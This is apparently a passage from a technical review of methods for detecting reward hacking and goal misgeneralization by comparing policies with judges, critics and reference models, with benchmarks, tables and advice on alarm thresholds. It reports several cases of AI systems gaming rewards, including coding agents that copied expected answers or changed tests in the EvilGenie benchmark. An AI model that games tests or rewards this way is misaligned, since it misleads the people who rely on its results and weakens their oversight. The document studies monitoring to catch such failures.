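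An agent that ignores the coin often collects it anyway, because the coin is in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple script that kept moving right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50%, and the researchers think the agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid hazards. Labelling each run by whether the agent got the coin would count more than half of this faulty policy's runs as healthy. As a similar control, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would have run into an invisible coin.

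CoinRun also makes it easy to train policies without the fault for comparison. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it much more reliably in the new levels, and more randomization helped further. By varying that percentage, researchers can produce a series of policies that have the fault to different degrees but whose training is otherwise the same.

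These agents have something like a built-in judge. PPO, the training method, uses an actor network to choose moves and a critic network to estimate how much reward will follow from the current position. Langosco and colleagues fed the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference.

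They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's values were highest just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. The researchers conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

The policy and the critic therefore disagreed every time, but neither tracked the coin. An alarm based on their disagreement would have gone off only at the wall, after the agent had passed most of the misplaced coins. With an ordinary solid wall it probably would not have gone off, because both favour heading right. The critic is a poor judge here because, unlike the game's own scoring code, it learned from the same levels as the policy, where the wall and the coin always appeared together.

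### Asking for help too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent's uncertainty could reveal goal misgeneralization. They trained one agent on the original levels and a second, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the expert chose the next move whenever the first agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold.

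Five of the methods measured uncertainty from the agent's action probabilities, for example by checking whether the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. With each of the five, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help when it had reached the far wall. It rarely asked when it encountered the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what differed from training.

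The agent's uncertainty had changed little between the training levels and the new ones. A threshold that Trinh and colleagues set to trigger requests on 20% of steps in the training levels triggered them on very nearly 20% of steps in the new ones, so anyone monitoring the number of requests would have seen nothing unusual.

Two other methods used an anomaly detector to request help when a scene looked unlike the training levels. One detector was trained on raw images and the other on the agent's internal representation of them. The raw-image version did slightly better than the action-based methods, and the internal-representation version did clearly better.

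The researchers also compared all of these methods with asking for help at random. For the same number of requests, random asking clearly beat the action-based methods and about matched the observation-based ones. They suspect that random asking spread the requests over the whole level, so the expert could often step in before the agent had passed the coin. Without this baseline, the improvement over no help would have looked like evidence that the agent could detect that something was wrong. The number of coins collected depends on the quality of the expert's help as well as the timing of the requests. Counting how many requests came as the agent approached the coin would be a more informative test of an alarm.

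To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two help-seeking rules directly on the levels with moved coins. Both did far better than every other method. The rule based on raw images triggered requests for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule based on the agent's internal representation triggered them 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time without it. Its requests came mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

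Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin, presumably because the agent never needed it. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the second rule did very well by detecting ledges and would have gained little from information about the coin even if some was available. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the internal representation would be a more direct check.

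If they are right, no method that relies on this agent's internal state can detect that the coin is misplaced. That requires a judge that sees the scene for itself, as the expert did. Comparing the expert's preferred action with the agent's at every step would have tested the disagreement alarm directly, but Trinh and colleagues used the expert only to provide help.

### Two candidate rewards

Armstrong and colleagues used disagreement between two possible rewards to find out what the agent should be doing. Their algorithm, which belongs to the company Aligned AI, collected images from the first 50 steps of 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. It then produced two rewards that both fitted the training levels but gave different scores in the new ones. One was high when the agent reached the right-hand end, and the other when it reached the coin.

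The algorithm can show a person one typical high-scoring image for each reward so that they can choose the correct reward. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. Another agent, trained on the average of the two rewards without human input, collected it in 65.42%. These agents beat the script that just moves right by 16 and 10 percentage points, while the standard agent beat it by less than 4.

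This resembles the committee methods of the 1990s, which also used disagreement to choose which question to ask someone who knew the answer. It worked here because the algorithm had images of the new levels and looked for a second explanation of the reward. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how often it would find the right alternative in other settings.

### Falling into lava

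Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested how a committee's members disagreed when agents lost competence. In small grid worlds with one square of lava, combining nine independently trained networks made the agent move into the lava less often on unfamiliar maps. But in a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only hazard, combining five agents did not significantly reduce the number of falls.

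They then asked whether the five agents could at least predict a fall. Each agent had its own estimate of future reward, and the researchers combined the estimates' average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ into a score, $U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. They tested it on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on only 10 levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions of a fall on the next step. It helped less for predicting falls ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on 25 levels.

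In this game, an agent that jumps towards lava lands in it several steps later and cannot change course in mid-air, so a warning one step before it lands is too late. A useful alarm would have to go off before the jump. A test should therefore measure timing from the last moment when someone could have prevented the harm, which may be well before the harm occurs.

This committee is also unsuited to detecting a wrong goal, because its five agents learned from the same levels and could all run past the coin.

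### Comparing a suspect policy with a trusted one

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* introduced an early benchmark for reward hacking, using simulations of traffic and of the response to COVID. In one task, a policy controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the reward measures average speed. Small policies let the car merge, which briefly slows the traffic. Larger ones stop it on the ramp, so the highway traffic never slows down. Average speed goes up, but so does average commute time, because the people in the stopped car never arrive.

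Under four of the nine flawed rewards in the study, the true reward fell suddenly once the policy reached a certain size. Developers who extrapolated from smaller policies would have had no warning. The flawed and true rewards also remained positively correlated in most cases, even when reward hacking occurred. A disagreement score averaged over many runs could therefore be low while the policy exploited the few important differences between the two rewards.

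The benchmark contains 74 policies, 38 of them faulty. One of the researchers labelled them by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones. For each task, the detector also receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable. The detector runs the suspect policy and, at regular intervals, compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in that situation. Detectors measure the difference with either the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, or the Hellinger distance. They then use either the average difference over a run or the range from the smallest to the largest. The table shows their AUROC.

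| Task and flaw in the reward | Faulty and sound policies | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 7 and 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 9 and 7 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed instead of commute time | 7 and 16 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 and 3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
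| COVID response, political cost ignored | 6 and 7 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and the two that did best on the bottleneck did worst on COVID. A developer would need to know which kind of failure to expect in order to choose a detector.

Even the good scores are less impressive than they look, because the groups are so small. On the first task, 81% means the detector put 17 of 21 pairs of policies in the right order, and a detector with no information would do at least that well 9% of the time. The study also reports each detector's best F-1 score, which combines precision with the share of faulty policies caught. On the first task, all three detectors reached 0.824, but flagging all ten policies gives the same score because seven of them are faulty.

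This comparison is close to the proposed alarm because it uses the policy's own action probabilities. But a trusted policy is only an example of acceptable behaviour, whereas a judge can rank two outcomes. The trusted policies were deliberately not the best available, so a policy that found a better way to merge would also differ from them and could set off the detector. A judge that measured commute time would score a smoother merge and a blocked ramp differently.

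### Unusual responses in a reward model's representation

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, October 2025) presents a detector for language models. It relies on InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. InfoRM is trained so that these numbers keep what helps predict people's preferences and leave out the rest.

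The detector first processes responses from the reference policy and records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their compressed representations. For a response from the trained policy, with representation $s$, it then calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu).$$

$D$ extends the idea of counting standard deviations from the mean to many numbers at once, allowing for correlations among them. If the reference responses follow a multidimensional bell curve, $D^2$ has a known distribution, and the detector flags any response whose distance is so large that it would be reached or exceeded less than 1% of the time. In 128 dimensions, the average of $D^2$ is 128 and the cut-off is about 168. The share of responses flagged is used to measure how badly the policy is hacking its reward.

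Miao and colleagues tested this on four language models of seven or eight billion parameters, using prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 identified the hacked responses by checking for heavy repetition, needless refusals and answers that strayed far from the question. In their plots, the hacked responses lie far from the reference policy's responses, while the trained policy's normal responses mostly overlap with the reference policy's. The flagged share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The researchers also used this share to decide when to stop training against an ordinary reward model, and the resulting policy beat both a policy trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty.

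The choice of representation was crucial, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacking. Even in InfoRM's representation, hacked and normal responses overlapped when simpler distance measures were used.

The detector compares the policy's responses with the reference policy's, so it can't distinguish bad new behavior from good new behavior. If training taught the policy to solve problems that the reference policy always got wrong, its correct solutions might be outliers too. The labels in this test also cover only fairly blatant failures. A fluent answer with a confident false claim might look much like the reference policy's ordinary answers, and GPT-4 was not instructed to look for false claims.

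Miao and colleagues also trained policies with a penalty on the same distance. These policies did well in GPT-4's comparisons and had some of the lowest flagged shares. However, the low shares are partly a result of the training, as they are with a penalty on a committee's disagreement.

### Judges that read code and transcripts

In a third group of tests, a judge examines the policy's work and decides whether it contains a hack. One example is *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a programming benchmark first released in November 2025. It gave coding agents 154 hard competition problems, each in a folder that also contained some of the tests and the script that ran them. An agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by changing the tests.

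The researchers kept up to 30% of each problem's tests hidden. A program that passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one may have cheated. People then reviewed the submissions flagged by any automated method and spot-checked the others.

Three commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, produced 14 hacks between them. Flagging submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one caught only seven of these, because four hacks passed every test and three failed the visible ones. The same rule also flagged seven submissions that were not hacks. Four were honest mistakes, such as a program that ran too slowly, and three were heuristics, or shortcuts that handle many cases without solving the general problem.

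Language models that read the submitted code did better. On submissions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 missed 2 of 11 hacks and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 297 submissions. (The paper gives the number of hacks as 12 in one place, but its detailed counts add up to 11.) Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. GPT-5 caught all four hacks the two agents produced on problems with sound tests, but with so few hacks, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate still extends to 60%. Any undetected hacks among the submissions that nobody reviewed would raise that upper limit.

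*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026) is much larger. It combined eleven public datasets of hacked and clean outputs, and asked six language models to judge 5,021 transcripts from six of those datasets. The models were mostly small and inexpensive, and received no special training. Their AUROC ranged from 81.7% to 96.2%. The table covers the five models that judged transcripts from every source.

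| Judge | AUROC | Clean transcripts flagged | Accuracy on tool-use transcripts | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.2% | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96.0% | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.6% | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.0% | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 81.7% | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four strongest judges in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in which an agent uses tools over many turns, and their detection rates for hacks were 25 to 28 points lower there than on the other datasets. Developers most need a monitor for long runs with tools, so this drop matters more than the high overall scores. The reason for the drop is unclear, because these two datasets also differ from the others in length, subject and types of hacking.

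Combining datasets can also distort an AUROC. A detector's AUROC rises when it scores an obvious hack from one dataset above an obviously clean answer from another, even if it cannot tell hacks from clean answers within either dataset. Quan and colleagues therefore also averaged the results by source, which lowered the best score to 95.1%. Matching each faulty policy with a healthy twin on the same prompts avoids the problem.

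Small changes to the judge's input can also affect its performance. Removing the policy's written reasoning from the transcripts raised the AUROC of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model from 77.9% to 84.9%. On a sample of 800 transcripts, the same change lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 97.7% to 95.0%. A test of the alarm should therefore fix the judge's input in advance, using the format the judge will receive in practice.

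The most important result for planted failures is that a trained detector can evidently learn features of how researchers made the examples, and these features may be absent from a failure that arises by itself. Quan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on labelled examples from five sources and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each source. Average AUROC rose from 85.9% to 89.5%, but on one source it fell from 86.9% to 72.9%. The drop was larger when the format changed. After training on free-form transcripts, the model scored 99.7% on new transcripts from the same sources but 44.5% on multiple-choice questions about hacking, which is below chance.

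### From these tests to a direct one

The table shows what each study used where the proposed alarm would use the policy's implied preferences and an outside judge.

| Study | In place of the policy's preferences | In place of the outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | The agent's movements | A critic trained on the same levels |
| Trinh and colleagues | The agent's uncertainty, or how unusual the scene was | Nothing, as the expert only gave help |
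| Armstrong and colleagues | One candidate reward | A second candidate reward |
| Kenton and colleagues | Five agents' estimates of future reward | Nothing beyond the same five agents |
| *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* | The policy's action probabilities | A trusted policy's action probabilities |
| Miao and colleagues | The policy's responses | The reference policy's responses |
| Gabor and colleagues | One submitted program | Hidden tests or a language model |
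| Quan and colleagues | One transcript | A language model |

None of the eight compares an estimate of the policy's preferences with an outside judge's verdicts. The actor-critic comparison and the trusted-policy benchmark come closest to estimating those preferences, since both examine what the policy favours in a given situation, but neither has an independent judge of outcomes. EvilGenie and RH-Detect have outside judges, but each verdict covers a single output. One output doesn't show whether the policy favours hacking over the alternatives or hacked by chance, so a judge that rejects it disagrees with the policy only in a loose sense.

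Two studies described earlier each cover another part of this test. Beigi and colleagues reconstructed the preferences of policies that had hacked their rewards, but they detected the hacking from labelled examples instead of a judge's scores. Liu and colleagues compared a policy's probabilities with a separate reward model, but they did this before any reward training and without groups of faulty and healthy policies.

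Researchers could test the alarm directly in CoinRun using existing components. Agents trained with different percentages of randomly placed coins would serve as the faulty and healthy policies, and an expert like the one Trinh and colleagues trained would serve as the judge. At each step, the alarm would compare the agent's favoured action with the expert's. Many disagreements would be harmless, such as jumping one step earlier or later, so the alarm should count only those where the expert's critic predicts a real loss of reward. The researchers would first have to run the critic on images with and without a coin, as Langosco and colleagues did, to confirm that its estimates respond to the coin. The alarm would pass if it went off before the faulty agents passed the coin, did so more often than random flagging at the same rate, and rarely went off for the healthy agents.

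For chatbots, the equivalent test is to train pairs of policies, one with a length bonus added to the reward model and one without, then compare their implicit rewards with the scores of a judge that gives no credit for length. Success would be a modest result, because the researchers would have chosen the judge knowing which flaw to expect. In a harder test, one team would plant several kinds of failure, and a second team would choose the judge and threshold without knowing which kinds had been planted.

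## Setting the threshold and answering an alarm

Developers can use a disagreement alarm to flag single responses for checking, or to detect a change across a whole stream of traffic. The two uses need separate thresholds, because a score that is too noisy to be reliable for any one response may still be informative when averaged over ten thousand.

### Flagging single responses

A disagreement score has no natural cut-off, so developers usually take one from normal traffic. They compute the score for a large sample of responses from a policy they have already checked, and set the threshold at a high percentile. At the 98th percentile, about 2% of sound responses will set off the alarm if future traffic resembles the sample.

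Even 2% is a lot when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot produces a million responses, 0.1% of them are bad, and the alarm catches 80% of the bad ones.

| | Responses | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,000 | 800 |
| Sound | 999,000 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,780 |

Under 4% of the alarms are real. Reviewing all the alarms at three minutes each would take a team more than 1,000 hours.

Most of this alarm's flags are false because bad responses are rare, not because the alarm is weak. A flag raises the odds that a response is bad 40-fold, from 1:999 to about 1:25. If the scores of good and bad responses follow bell curves of equal width, the alarm's AUROC is 98%, higher than that of any judge Quan and colleagues tested on reward hacking. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08% while the alarm still caught the same share of bad responses.

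Setting thresholds that strict takes a lot of data. With 1,000 normal responses, the 98th percentile depends on the 20 highest scores, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be as low as 1.2% or as high as 2.9%. A threshold meant to flag 0.1% of normal responses would depend on the single highest score, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4%.

The sample also has to come from a sound policy. If a policy already pads 5% of its answers, and developers set the threshold at the top 2% of that policy's own scores, the alarm can catch at most two in five of the padded answers.

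A second check on the flagged responses helps more than a stricter threshold. If the second check also catches 80% of bad responses and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones, and its errors are independent of the first alarm's, 640 bad responses and about 400 sound ones stay flagged. About 62% of the remaining alarms are then real. If the second check repeats half of the first alarm's false alarms, only 6% of the remaining alarms are real.

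The first check has to be cheap, because it runs on everything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose having a second language model read each finished answer without writing anything. Their score is the second model's perplexity, a measure of how much the answer surprises it:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_v(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

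where $p_v$ is the probability the second model gives to each of the answer's $T$ tokens. In their example, Llama-3-8B confidently gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigned that token a low probability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the score had an average AUROC of 73%, compared with 59% for the answering model's own uncertainty. Methods in which the second model writes its own answer did better, but cost ten to a hundred times as much or more.

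Whether 73% is good enough depends on the base rate. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold with 2% false alarms would catch about 12% of errors. About 85% of the flags would be right for a small model that gets half the exam questions wrong, but fewer than 1% would be right among the million responses in the example above. Gorbett and Jana therefore suggest using the score to choose which responses get a more intensive check. A team that can review 500 responses a day could take the 500 with the highest scores, plus a random sample to find errors with low scores.

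### Noticing that a stream has changed

The same million responses are easier to interpret as a whole. If none were bad, the alarm would sound about 20,000 times. With 1,000 bad responses, it would sound about 20,780 times, and chance alone would move the count by about 140. The developers could be confident that something had changed, although they couldn't tell which alarms were real.

That reasoning holds only if the false alarm rate stays at exactly 2%. If exam season brought more mathematics questions and raised the rate to 2.1%, there would be 1,000 extra alarms even though nothing was wrong.

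Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, give the example of a feature that is pure noise. A shift in its values changes the data but should not affect a model's performance. Standard tests for distribution shift don't measure performance, so they can prompt developers to retrain a model that still works. An estimate of the error rate on the new data would be more useful, and disagreement can sometimes provide one for classifiers without labels.

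### When disagreement equals error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design and compared their predictions on new images. Classifiers trained on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were each wrong on an average of 34% of new images. Two classifiers with that error rate could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 68% of the images, but on average these pairs disagreed about as often as each classifier was wrong.

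| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting parameters | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting parameters only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The last two rows are the most practical because both networks can use all the labelled data, and the developers then need only unlabelled images to estimate the error.

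Jiang and colleagues prove that the equality holds on average if the networks are calibrated as a group. This means that when 80% of all the networks that the training could produce call an image a cat, it really is a cat 80% of the time. Take a choice between two classes, and look only at images for which a share $q$ of the networks choose the first. Two random networks disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the group is calibrated, the first class is correct for a share $q$ of those images, so a random network is wrong with probability

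$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q),$$

which is the same. With $q$ at 0.8, both are 32%. If the first class is in fact correct for only 60% of the images, disagreement is still 32%, but the error rate is 44%.

Calibration is therefore essential, but it is least reliable where developers most need the estimate. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test set and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on the CIFAR-10 test set, and was worse overall on CINIC-10. Kirsch and Gal also call the argument circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

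The equality sometimes holds despite a shift. When Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on another, it held approximately for pretrained networks except in three cases, including the shift from photographs to sketches. Kirsch and Gal likewise found that error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement. Calibration does not explain the pattern in these experiments, so it is hard to know in advance when it will fail.

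Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, offer a partial check. Earlier work had found that if researchers plot many classifiers' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often fall on a line, once they have transformed both axes with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi^{-1}$. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens with neural networks, the rates at which pairs of networks agree fall on nearly the same line. Agreement requires no labels, so developers can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to convert a known accuracy into an estimate for the new data:

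$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b.$$

For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, the agreement rates gave $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$. A network with 95% accuracy on clear pictures should then get 88% of the foggy ones right. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87%.

Developers should distrust the estimate if the agreement rates do not fall on a line. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of a refined version of the method and of using raw agreement to estimate accuracy. An R² of 1 means the agreement rates fit a line perfectly.

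| Shift | R² of agreement line | Error of line method | Error of raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

The method requires at least three networks, but versions saved during a single training run worked nearly as well as separately trained networks. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models.

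### A monitor for harmful change

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a three-stage method for detecting whether a classifier has probably got worse. It does not estimate the error rate.

1. **Train.** The developers fit a classifier whose last layer gives a bell curve of possible scores for each class, instead of one score. The average prediction is the one that users see.
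2. **Calibrate.** They draw a batch of familiar inputs that were not in the training set. For each input, they sample many alternative predictions from the bell curves. This produces many alternative sets of predictions for the batch, and they record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the average prediction. They repeat this for many batches to learn the normal range.
3. **Deploy.** They compute the same maximum for a batch of new inputs and raise the alarm if it is at or above, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded values.

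The alternatives stand in for other classifiers that fit the training data about as well. If all such classifiers would treat the new inputs alike, the shift does not affect anything they use, and disagreement stays low. This is how the method is meant to ignore harmless change. If they would treat the new inputs differently, the training data did not determine how to classify those inputs.

Unlike its main rival, Detectron, D3M does not need the training data after calibration, which matters for hospitals that cannot keep patient records on every device. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains that Detectron trains a new model to disagree with the deployed one on the new data, and raises the alarm if the new model disagrees much more often than it would on familiar data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses a similar idea for pretrained models that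 make predictions from tables. It fine-tunes the model to contradict its own first predictions on new data while still fitting familiar examples, and flags the new data if this worsens the fit unusually little.

### What D3M guarantees

The guarantees apply to an idealized version of the method that can search all the classifiers with low error on the training distribution. They assume two classes and a fixed rule for correct labels. If none of the low-error classifiers disagrees with the deployed one more on new data than on old, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If any of them does, and the maximum disagreement across all of them also rises, the method detects the change with high probability given enough new inputs.

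Sometimes one classifier disagrees more on the new data, but the maximum does not rise because a different classifier already disagreed just as much on the old data. The detection rate is then at best on the order of the false-alarm rate, no matter how many inputs the developers collect. This is less likely when the deployed classifier is more accurate, because fewer other classifiers can match its accuracy while disagreeing with it.

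Even with the guarantee against false alarms, an alarm can sound when the deployed classifier is right about the new inputs and the alternatives are wrong, because the guarantee defines a harmful shift by disagreement rather than error. For example, a model trained on younger patients might work well for older ones, but the alarm would still sound if other models that fit the younger patients failed on the older ones.

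Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which disagreement and true deterioration are supposed to coincide. No event's probability may change by more than $\kappa$ between the old and new inputs, and the probability of disagreement with some alternative classifier must rise by at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error rate. But disagreement between two classifiers is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most $\kappa$. When there is a shift to detect, the condition therefore cannot be met. The theory supports D3M as a detector of unfamiliar inputs on which good classifiers could differ, while the evidence that it detects deterioration comes from experiments.

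In the experiments, the threshold allowed 10% false alarms. The table shows how often each method, given batches of 10 or 50 inputs, detected shifts known to reduce accuracy.

| Data | D3M, 10 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 24% | 69% | 82% |
| Recreated CIFAR-10 test set | 40% | 37% | 74% | 83% |
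| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 97% | 99% | 96% |

D3M's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart disease at 50 inputs. On the same data, a plain test for distribution shift detected 98% of the changes. A test that reacts to any shift can do very well when every shift in the experiment is harmful, so the hospital results on harmless change better show what D3M adds.

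Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on later records in six-month blocks. Its accuracy hardly changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, though some of the other methods did so more often. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more patients of other ages, its accuracy fell and all the methods detected the change.

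A 10% false-alarm rate applies to each batch. A team that tested one batch a day would get about three false alarms a month, so it might reasonably wait for two alarms in a row before acting.

### From class labels to open-ended text

Some of this applies to chatbots. Developers can set a threshold by running the same calculation on many normal batches, then check whether a new batch falls outside the usual range. A judge that picks the better of two responses is also a classifier, so something like D3M could monitor it. This would detect when responses were unfamiliar to the judge, but not whether the policy had erred.

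The estimates of error are harder to apply to open questions. Two class labels either match or differ, but two correct answers to an open question rarely use the same words, and a question about how to comfort a friend has no single correct answer. The second model's perplexity also depends on wording, so an unusual phrase can raise it as much as a false statement can. Gorbett and Jana tested perplexity on exam questions, trivia and school mathematics, all of which have definite answers.

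Turning the problem into two-way choices between responses solves the difficulty with wording but not the problem of shared errors. When two runs of the same training are equally accurate, their disagreement equals their error rate only if they share half their errors. Policies trained against the same flawed reward model may share nearly all of them. If every run learns to prefer padded answers, the runs agree, so the estimated error falls as the reward hacking spreads.

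A policy and a judge are not two runs of the same training, so the rate at which they disagree need not match the policy's error rate. In the first example of a two-way choice, the policy erred on 10% of choices and the judge on 30%, and they disagreed on 34%, more than three times the policy's error rate.

The same weakness exists outside language models. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reviews ways to monitor models that make risk decisions, such as those whose mistakes come to light only months later. According to the review, disagreement between models produces fewer false alarms than signals from a single model because models tend to agree when a change is harmless, but disagreement cannot reveal a change that affects every model in the same way.

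### Judges on live traffic

*Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores chat responses as users receive them. A new chatbot starts in a test zone, and a person must approve it before it enters production. If its scores later drop below a set threshold, the system automatically suspends it until someone investigates.

This uses the judge's score alone, without an estimate of what the policy prefers, so it would leave a flattering policy running if the judge rewards flattery. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends a broader set of measurements for deployed systems, including disagreement among verifiers and responses with "unusually high reward but weak independent validation". Looking for such responses would catch the flattering policy if the independent check did not also reward flattery.

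The survey also recommends recording thresholds, judge prompts and scoring rules together with the version of the reward model. Without that record, a team that sees more alarms in June than in May cannot tell whether the policy changed or somebody edited the judge's instructions.

### What to do when the alarm sounds

The developers first have to decide whether to hold a flagged response or let it through. In the base-rate example, there are about 25 false alarms for every real one, so holding every flagged response is worthwhile only if stopping a bad one does more than 25 times as much good as delaying a sound one does harm. That is unlikely for comments on a poem, which the system can let through and log for later review, but much more likely when an agent is about to delete files or transfer money. The system has to hold the response before the irreversible step. In CoinRun, most of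 the requests for help came too late, after the agent had passed the coin.

Next, they take the disputed case to a third source that has information neither the policy nor the judge had. This could mean running the code, looking up the medical guideline or giving an expert an hour with the documents. Whoever does the check should see the competing responses without knowing which one the policy or the judge favoured. Another language model with the same prompt and no new information is a poor choice, because it may repeat the judge's mistake.

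The third source's verdict then determines what to correct.

| Verdict | What erred | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's choice is better | The policy | Fix the cause in training, then retrain or return to an earlier version |
| The policy's choice is better | The judge | Revise its instructions or training data, then reset the threshold |
| Both choices are bad | Both | Correct each separately |
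| The choices are equally good | Neither | Record a false alarm |

One case seldom justifies retraining a model, so it makes sense to group the verdicts by type of prompt and type of mistake. For example, ten mistakes about drug doses need a different response from ten unrelated mistakes.

When the policy is at fault, the training reward model can help identify the cause. If it also scores the bad response higher, the policy has probably learned a flaw in the reward, and retraining without fixing that flaw would teach the same error again. If it scores the good response higher, the reward was right about this case and the policy failed to learn or generalize from it, so more training on similar prompts may be enough.

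After any correction, the developers should compare the new version with the old one. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) shows that this takes few labels. Where two versions of a classifier give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so those items cannot affect the difference in their error rates. In realistic updates, the versions agree on 80 to 99.9% of traffic, and only the rest needs labels. Those labels show whether the update raised the error rate, but not what either version's error rate is. Measuring the errors that a policy and judge share still requires labels on items where they agree.

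The threshold also needs checking when the policy changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that monitors that read a model's internal activity lost accuracy when the model changed. Monitors of the model's responses lost about 8 points of AUROC, and monitors of its prompts lost about 3. Retraining the monitor typically recovered nearly all of the loss. A disagreement score uses the policy's probabilities rather than its internal activity, but those probabilities also change with every update.

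### Keeping one judge out of training

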